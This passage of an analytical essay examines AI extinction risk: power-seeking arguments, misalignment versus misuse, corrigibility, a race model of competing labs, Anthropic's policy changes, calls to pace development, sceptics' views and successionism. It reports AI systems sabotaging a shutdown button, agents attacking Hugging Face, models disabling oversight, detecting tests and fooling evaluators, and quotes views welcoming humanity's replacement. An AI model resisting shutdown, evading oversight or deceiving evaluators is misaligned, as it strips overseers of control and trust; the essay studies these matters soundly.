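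Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer two other objections. The philosopher Sharadin argues that extreme power may be no more useful than a moderate amount, and that trying to overpower humanity has drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior system, and that more resources always help with an open-ended goal such as "maximize pleasure", though not with a limited one such as "have fun tonight". The second objection is that an AI may have no consistent goal, only a set of habits that different situations trigger. They expect any system capable of all human intellectual work to be able to plan, and note that habits can include seizing power if this was useful in training. But they concede that systems driven by habits or limited goals may be less dangerous than people often assume.

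Experiments have not settled the question. Palisade Research reported that an AI had sabotaged a shutdown button, which it linked to the long-standing prediction. According to a commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated and found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do. If so, the test is poor evidence either way about a more capable system with a clear goal.

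Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think misaligned AGI would be dangerous even if the theory of instrumental convergence were wrong. They imagine learning that superintelligent aliens able to annihilate humanity are on their way, and that nobody can predict what the aliens want. Their arrival would not be safe just because every theory about their goals had failed.

### Why the least cautious builder decides

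Suppose that MIRI is right and that five companies could each build a superintelligent system. Four stop after a failed safety test, but the fifth thinks the test was unrealistic and carries on, and everyone dies. The least cautious company with the means to build the system decides the outcome, much as the most optimistic actor does in the unilateralist's curse. The fifth company's good intentions would help only if they led it to stop.

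The builders' characters therefore still matter, despite what the book's title might suggest, because they affect whether anyone builds the system at all. One capable builder who disregards the warnings is enough for disaster, which makes disregarded warnings more important. Malice becomes less important, because a kind but overconfident engineer would cause the same result as one who wants to kill everyone.

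Selfish people would also have less reason to build superintelligence. MIRI compares it to a global suicide bomb that goes off at an unpredictable time and kills its developer along with everyone else. A would-be dictator who believed this would not expect to rule with it. He would build it only if he doubted the warning or thought the chance of power worth the risk. Evidence of the danger might stop him, but he would be encouraged by evidence that superintelligence obeys its owner.

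Malice would matter somewhat more if most builders stopped. MIRI calls for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with advanced AI work allowed only at a limited number of monitored sites. Under such a ban, many well-meaning optimists would give up, so people who wanted the catastrophe might make up a larger share of those still trying in secret. The authorities would have to keep them from getting the necessary computer chips. People disagree about whether a smaller AI disaster would persuade governments to agree to such a ban.

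The argument does not cover weaker systems, which people may control well enough to misuse.

### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the danger of a misaligned AGI seriously, but they also worry about an aligned one, because a system that could overpower humanity to pursue its own goals could also do so on somebody's orders. Its operators might seize control covertly or use it to manipulate people into accepting them as leaders.

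A would-be dictator needs an AI system that obeys him, because establishing a dictatorship takes many steps and nobody could carry them out through a system that kept pursuing its own aims. A partly aligned system might still obey long enough to carry out a single catastrophic act. Someone who wants to kill everyone may not need obedience at all, because if MIRI is right, a superintelligence that obeys nobody would do so anyway.

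Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that two widely studied groups of alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier:

- **Learning from feedback.** People or other AI models rate a model's answers, and developers train it to produce answers that would get high ratings. They usually want it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness works against misuse, but a model without the training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less useful to a criminal in the first place.
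- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and insert them to change its behaviour. The same method can make a model more dishonest or more inclined to seek power.

The risk depends on who can use these techniques. Anyone with access to a model can try a jailbreak, an input designed to get around its refusals. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, requires more access, and a small amount can undo safety training. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders lack unless the weights are public or stolen. Developers have the most access and skill, and a government could force them to use both.

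Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a better way to reduce the tradeoff is robustness research, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. It could block jailbreaks without giving anyone a new way to direct the system. They call their conclusions speculative and acknowledge that they examined only a few techniques. They give reasons to expect more misuse but don't estimate how much.

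The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that a fully aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want, including dominating others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on whose goals the system shares. A system that serves one company puts everyone outside the company at risk, but nobody would be left outside if it served every being whose interests count morally. In practice this protection is weaker than it seems, since someone might retrain the system to serve a smaller group.

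The tradeoff also depends on whether the system keeps up with changes in its operators' goals. If it does, they can use it for long and elaborate plans. If it keeps the goals they had during training, such plans become harder, but the system may become misaligned as the operators change their minds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore call the relation a context-dependent tradeoff rather than a strict dilemma.

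The paper also suggests other measures that could reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse: slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments before release, and making it clear who is liable for harm. Whether to publish a model's weights is harder to judge, because publishing them lets more people misuse the model, while keeping them secret leaves the power with a few people. The paper does not recommend giving up on alignment, which may be worth having even if it always makes misuse more likely.

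### Obedience and good values

Suppose a user asks an AI system to help spread a lethal virus. A system that obeys its user would help. A system that obeys its developer would refuse if the developer had forbidden such requests. A system with good values would refuse because of the harm to the victims, even if the request came from the developer. The table shows how each kind of system would behave if it worked as designed.

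| Design | Malicious user | Malicious developer | Mistake in its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys its user | Helps | Helps | The user can stop it |
| Obeys its developer | Refuses if the developer has forbidden the request | Helps | The developer can correct it |
| Has good values and accepts correction | Refuses | Refuses until retrained | The developer can correct it |
| Has good values and resists correction | Refuses | Refuses | Perhaps nobody can correct it |

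A system with good values would therefore stop a malicious user, but it would stop a malicious developer only if the developer could not rewrite those values. Safety researchers often want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, anyone able to correct a system's goals could also replace them with terrible ones. Companies also have a commercial reason to favour obedience, since few customers want an assistant that resists their instructions.

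Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could reliably produce any of the systems in the table. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, they argue that nobody should expect to get an AI's goals exactly right on the first try, and that a smart AI would by default resist later changes. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, they say that researchers have struggled even to define corrigible behaviour in simple models.

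Max Harms, who has developed a theory of corrigibility, proposes making it an AI's only goal. According to an interview with Robert Wiblin, a system that also aims to make the world good has a reason to resist a shutdown that would interfere with that aim. Harms acknowledges that hardly anyone has tested his proposal. If it worked, the system's effect on the world would depend heavily on who had authority over it.

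The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* sets a less demanding target, roughly an AI that follows instructions safely. Carlsmith agrees that even small flaws could be dangerous in a system that pursued long-term goals as far as possible. But he does not think developers need to build such a system, and he expects this target to leave much more room for error. An AI that met his target could refuse a request to spread a virus, though someone able to retrain it might remove the refusal.

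### If alignment proves tractable

Some people who take the danger seriously think Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident that alignment will fail. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online reply to their book, developers may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could train a system that reliably follows instructions on research projects that would take a human expert a year, then tell it to build a slightly more capable system that also follows instructions reliably. Each new system would build the next in the same way, so none would have to align one vastly more intelligent than itself.

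The reply gives some evidence that instruction-following carries over to new situations. Models trained to follow instructions for answering questions in English also followed instructions in other languages and in programming. The reply also disputes the comparison with evolution, because most people still want children of their own even though they have contraception.

Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated such a plan. They argue in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and so would be too dangerous to trust before the problem was solved. According to the online reply, many systems with the ability of an ordinary expert might be enough.

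A commenter objected that developers can reward only what they can judge. In an early experiment, a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because this fooled the human evaluators. An AI might similarly learn to produce alignment research that only looks sound. This is a serious problem for the plan, because checking whether a change has made an AI more trustworthy is much harder than checking whether a program runs. The person who replied does not claim the plan is sure to work, and thinks the book's arguments are compatible with a chance of AI takeover anywhere between 10% and 90%.

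If alignment proves tractable, more of the remaining risk will come from people. If a builder has a 95% chance of losing control of her system, her aims can affect the outcome in only 5% of cases. If that chance is 10%, her aims can affect the outcome in 90% of cases.

Her aims could then affect everyone. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone with a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. The online reply proposes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when free to rule alone. Its writer thinks most humans would fail, and recalls a seemingly kind college friend who said he would murder everyone and replace them with computing matter designed to feel as much pleasure as possible. A student's remark is a poor guide to what he would do. But the plan for safe superintelligence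 starts with systems that follow instructions, so much would depend on who gave the first instructions.

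## The view that competition matters more than the people in charge

People who stress competition expect competitive pressure to explain most disregarded warnings, whoever is in charge. Suppose an AI company's board dismisses a chief executive who wanted to release a system after it failed a safety test, and appoints someone more careful. A month later, a rival prepares to release a similar system. The new chief executive believes the warning and wants nobody to come to harm. But she expects to lose customers, staff and investors if she waits, and she thinks the rival is careless, so she releases her company's system.

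### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. No team wants a disaster, but the danger can still be very high. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

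Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

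Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both start with complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety to 0.99, its chance of winning rises to about 51%. This raises its expected payoff by about 0.01, because losing is worth nothing. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster, but this matters only in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway, so it lowers the expected payoff by only about 0.005. Both teams therefore make the cut.

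As both teams keep cutting safety, winning becomes worth less because the winner's AI is less likely to work. At a safety level of 0.5, a further cut of 0.01 would gain a team 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and lose it the same amount, so both stop there. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, as it had at the start, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

When n teams know nothing about capabilities, the same calculation gives a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. The table shows the chance of disaster under the model's formulas for capabilities between 0 and 1.

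| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Having more teams raises the danger because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI riskier. Greater hostility between teams also raises the danger, because a loss to a rival is then worse for each team.

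Knowing rivals' progress raises the danger because teams cut precautions when the race is close. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's lead limits how much safety it can keep. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, it can keep a safety level of 0.6, since the other team could overtake it only by dropping all precautions. With a lead of 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. Two teams' capabilities differ on average by only a third of the range, which gives the 67% chance of disaster in the table. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, to compensate.

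The danger also depends on how much a team gains by cutting corners. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, skill would matter more, and two uninformed teams with an enmity of 1 would not cut corners at all.

All the teams in the model have the same values, so swapping their leaders would change nothing. But enmity is an attitude, and real people differ in it. Halving it cuts the two uninformed teams' chance of disaster from 50% to zero. If the disaster is human extinction, a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success no better than everyone's death, which is a strange attitude. Someone who expects the rival to establish a permanent dictatorship might come close to it. An executive who only fears losing market share should not, although she might act as if she did because she doubted the warning. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology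 and merging projects.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out the safeguards required at each level of capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

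Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.
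- The political climate had turned against regulation, and the US federal government had made little progress on AI safety.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections.

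*The pause Anthropic deleted*, from Mentat (2026), objects that Anthropic removed its one unconditional promise and left the decision to pause to its leaders. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. That freedom is weaker than a promise, because a company that breaks a promise at least has to explain itself. However, the promise was never as firm as it sounded, because Anthropic could rewrite the old policy at any time.

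A company known for its concern with safety gave its rivals as a reason for loosening a commitment, as the race model would predict. Of its three reasons, only the weakness of the tests would apply to a company without rivals, which could wait until it had better security. But competition is also a convenient excuse for a company that wants to proceed anyway, so its stated reasons don't prove that it would have waited if it had been alone.

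### Requests to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. They said "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. More than 1,200 people had signed within days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

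Some of these people believed the warnings. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, the week before the Axios report.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more direct appeal on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and during a test OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought more capable agents with similar flaws could cause a catastrophe. His plan had three steps:

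1. Each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it, with access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this step lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

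Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. The next day he said companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". The endorsement required no sacrifice from him, and International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* noted that Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the plan.

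Others were suspicious, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported. The investor David Sacks said the easiest way for the companies not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the proposed coordination a cartel. These objections conflict, since Sacks wanted the companies to agree among themselves and Gomez feared what they would agree to. Antitrust law may be a real obstacle to coordination, though it does not stop a company from slowing down alone. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could deter companies even from demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

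Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race even if it knows the other will stop, so an agreement needs penalties. If the companies mean what they say, their problem is easier, because each would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which distinguishes these cases. Unlike the 2013 model, it allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning. Two rivals may both pause, both race, or both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the remaining case, the leader would pause but the one behind would use the pause to overtake it.

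Evaluators inside each company could help if rivals only fear that the others will cheat, but they would do little about a follower that wants to overtake the leader. The New Indian Express interprets Amodei as seeing China as that kind of follower. He asks the United States to restrict China's supply of chips, but according to the article, the follower in the model stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, not when it has fewer chips. Checking an agreement between countries would also be hard. Satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, but from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering users' questions.

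### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a form of the argument from replaceability, which holds that a careful developer should continue because a worse one will take its place if it stops. The argument justifies proceeding only if the rival is likely to build the system anyway and the rival's version would be more dangerous. Building first must also have a good chance of preventing the rival's version, without bringing the danger closer.

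Consider again the executive who thinks her system has a 5% chance of causing extinction and her rival's has a 10% chance. Let r be the probability that the rival builds if she stops, and d the probability that her system displaces the rival's if she builds. If the two dangers are independent, the total risks are:

Risk if she stops = 10% × r

Risk if she builds = 5% + 95% × (1 − d) × r × 10%

If the rival is certain to build, she reduces the risk by building only if she has more than a 47% chance of displacing the rival's system. If the rival has a 70% chance of building, she needs about a 70% chance of displacing its system. If the rival has a 50% chance or less of building, she cannot reduce the risk by building. If she is wrong to think her system is safer, and it is as dangerous as the rival's, building it never reduces the risk.

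The calculation leaves out time. If she stops, even a rival who is certain to build the technology may take longer to do so, and Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. *America First*, a self-described speculative online essay, suggests that trailing developers may depend on the advances that leading US companies make public. If so, the leaders would also slow their followers by slowing down, which would weaken the claim that "someone else will build it."

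The argument is weakest when every company uses it. Suppose that five companies each put their own risk at 5% and every other company's at 10%. They cannot all be right, because each would have to be safer than the other four. If the true risk is 10% for each, the risks are independent and all five build, the chance of catastrophe is 41%. It would be zero if all five stopped, but each builds because it expects the others to. If a sixth developer would build regardless, the argument could hold for the safest of the five at best, and the other four would still add to the danger.

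A group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 after a dispute with its executives and founded Anthropic, saying they would put safety first, but their company also became another competitor. In the race model, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% when the teams are uninformed and have an enmity of 1. Amodei answers that a careful company can start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its scaling policy within months.

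Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top, and that it could set a good example from second place. The copied policies are evidence that one company can influence others, but it is unclear from them whether that influence outweighs the extra speed.

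### What the leaders of a few companies can change

A farmer who grows less wheat has almost no effect on the world's supply because thousands of others grow it too, but advanced AI has far fewer suppliers. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says he thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, the decisions of two chief executives could affect the pace of the whole field.

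Companies in the same race have made different choices, and some leaders have slowed down without waiting for rivals. Besides OpenAI's training pause in August, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei said the company probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

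A leading company's decision to slow down is weaker evidence for the importance of individuals than it may seem, because the race model also predicts that a company with a known lead can take more precautions. Karpf argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Slowing down while behind would be better evidence that a company's leaders had resisted the pressure.

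Critics also doubt how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check the original training date. It concedes, though, that Anthropic's share-listing documents had disclosed a delay of over a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks this wait is hopelessly short. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

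Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, which may partly reflect how long he thinks one company can wait alone, although he calls the shorter wait an experiment and says Anthropic may extend it. But no law or agreement required even the 14 days, and a different chief executive could have chosen not to wait at all.

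## The reasons of those who reject the warnings or welcome the outcome

An executive may believe the warnings and still build a dangerous AI system because her rivals would build it anyway. Other people carry on because they think the warnings are wrong or that slowing down would do more harm than good. They want humanity to survive and expect that it will. A smaller group expects AI to replace humanity and accepts this or even hopes for it.

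A person can doubt the warnings and still care about the outcome. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) is "quite skeptical" that AI will kill everyone, but thinks such an extinction would be "unimaginably terrible".

### The case against the warnings

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is among the best-known sceptics. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from an interview on Lex Fridman's podcast. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually, which would give developers time to correct mistakes. He also expects defences to keep up with attacks. An AI that tried to manipulate someone, he argues, would first have to get past that person's AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. He thinks advances will spread through the industry too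 quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

In the same interview, LeCun argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Evolution gave that desire to some social species, including ours, and engineers need not build it into machines. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI would have human ambitions, but a weaker one to the theory of instrumental convergence, which predicts that a system would seek power because power helps with its other goals.

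LeCun's argument also depends on failures being survivable, as when a spam filter misses a message and someone deletes it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, replies that an existential failure allows no second attempt. Koçak and colleagues found that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but differ on how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The rapid spread of advances may also weaken LeCun's argument, because more organisations could release a dangerous system.

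The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will bring sudden change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well. A new capability has little effect until companies turn it into products and other organisations change how they work. This happens slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because of regulation, liability and the need to test. They expect people to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable on less important ones.

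They also think some remedies would be worse than the danger. In their view, restricting advanced AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and leave society badly prepared if the technology leaked. They prefer to make society more resilient, for example through better computer security, which would help whether or not the worst warnings are right.

Their argument is weak where it relies on people withholding trust until a system has earned it. A few leaders in a hurry could give a system wide access before then, and an AI company can do this with its own systems without waiting for customers to adopt them. Careful leaders could also misjudge a system, since models now often detect when someone is testing them.

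Other sceptics point to a long record of failed predictions. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the ways people expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation. That record is a reason to distrust anyone who is certain of doom. But some of the predictions failed partly because people acted on them, for instance by passing laws against pollution.

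### Counting delay in lives

Some people oppose delay because they expect AI to save lives. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that it is a form of murder when people die because an AI that could have saved them was blocked.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of a world population of 8 billion. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it existed. Delaying it by one year would then result in 60 million deaths. If we count only people alive today, and count every death equally, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

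Two people with the same values who do the same calculation can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% should oppose it, because even if it removed the danger completely, it would save only 40 million lives on average. Someone who thinks a year of research would cut the risk from 10% to 8% should support it, because it would save 160 million.

The result also depends on how many deaths the AI would prevent. If it prevented only one in ten, a year's delay would lead to 6 million additional deaths, and would be justified if it reduced the risk by 0.075 percentage points. Delaying superintelligence would also cause fewer deaths if weaker AI systems could provide many of the same cures in the meantime.

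Counting future generations changes the answer far more. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian who counts future lives should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The argument from lost lives is therefore most persuasive to people who think the risk is tiny and give little weight to those not yet born.

### What experts believe and what they know

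If sceptics simply don't know the arguments, explaining them should help. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% of them responded (111 people). Two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

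Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The table shows how many respondents agreed with each statement, and each group's average on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

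| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

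At least 20% of the experts must have agreed with the statements in both the first and last rows, since 43% agreed with one and 77% with the other. These experts evidently think that people exaggerate the danger but that researchers should still worry about it.

Many respondents did not know the ideas behind the warnings. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, while 21% said they knew it fairly well or well. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

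Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the warnings than from disagreement with their premises. The survey is weak evidence for this, partly because people who already worry about AI have a reason to learn the vocabulary. The safety researchers, about ten people at most, also came largely from a single fellowship programme, and their answers alone could account for part of the correlation. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

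Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. None clearly changed people's minds. The passages took less than five minutes to read, which is brief exposure, but the result does not support the hope that a better explanation would persuade most sceptics.

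Wishes may also affect beliefs. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AI off, and people who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. The survey cannot show whether confidence in being able to turn AI off makes people keener on AGI or the reverse.

### When disbelief is an honest judgement

Most public disagreement about extinction seems to concern what will happen rather than what would be good. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning behind guests' opinions on Fridman's podcast. They found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones, and compared them in 9,182 pairs. In 82% of these pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Values mattered much more in the debate over AI companions, where guests disagreed about whether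 a relationship with a machine was worth having.

Podcast guests may have private reasons that differ from the ones they give, and few would say publicly that they don't mind extinction. The speakers also left value judgements unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the researchers' software had to infer many of them. But the finding fits the example of the one-year delay, where people with the same values reach opposite conclusions.

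Events in 2026 gave sceptics some reasons to reconsider. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is evidence against the idea that AI systems are tools that stay within the tasks people set. Another belief in Field's survey, with which 42% agreed, was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Amodei's statement that AI had begun to speed up its own development gives some reason to doubt this, but he runs a company that benefits from impressive claims, so outside confirmation would be stronger evidence.

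A sceptic can answer some of this evidence. The harm to Hugging Face was limited, and better computer security might have prevented it. The models that disabled their oversight in laboratory tests had been told to reach a goal "at all costs". Anthropic said its tests of biological knowledge did not prove that the risk was high. None of these results shows whether people could recover from the failure of a far more capable system, which is what LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about.

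A sceptic who calls a test unrealistic should be able to describe a realistic one and say beforehand what result would change his mind. If he rejects every alarming test but accepts every reassuring one, he is probably protecting a conclusion he wants. A financial interest is a reason to check his reasoning more carefully, although it does not make him wrong. The same applies to safety researchers whose funding depends on the danger being real.

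An honest sceptic can still cause a catastrophe. The three executives who release a system after it fails a safety test may sincerely think the test meant nothing. If so, the fault is in their judgement, not their aims, and better evidence might stop them.

### From "mind children" to the "worthy successor"

Better evidence of danger would have less effect on people who do not regard the replacement of humans by machines as a disaster. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of their view in *Mind Children* (1988). He described intelligent machines as the children of our minds and wrote that people would benefit from their work for a time, then fade away like aged parents. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) names Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as forerunners of today's techno-utopians. Many techno-utopians are not successionists, however, because they want technology to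 improve human lives.

Yudkowsky, now one of the most prominent people warning about AI, wrote in 1998 that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", according to Arc. The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. He later changed his mind, which shows that someone can hold this view seriously and still give it up.

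Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the most eminent researcher to defend succession openly. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton compares AI systems to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaved. When asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, he said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". He thought it would be OK for humans to disappear if they really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

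The best-known remarks by a business leader are second-hand. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled in *Life 3.0* that Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought it would be wrong to restrain it. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, says the conversation took place at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015.

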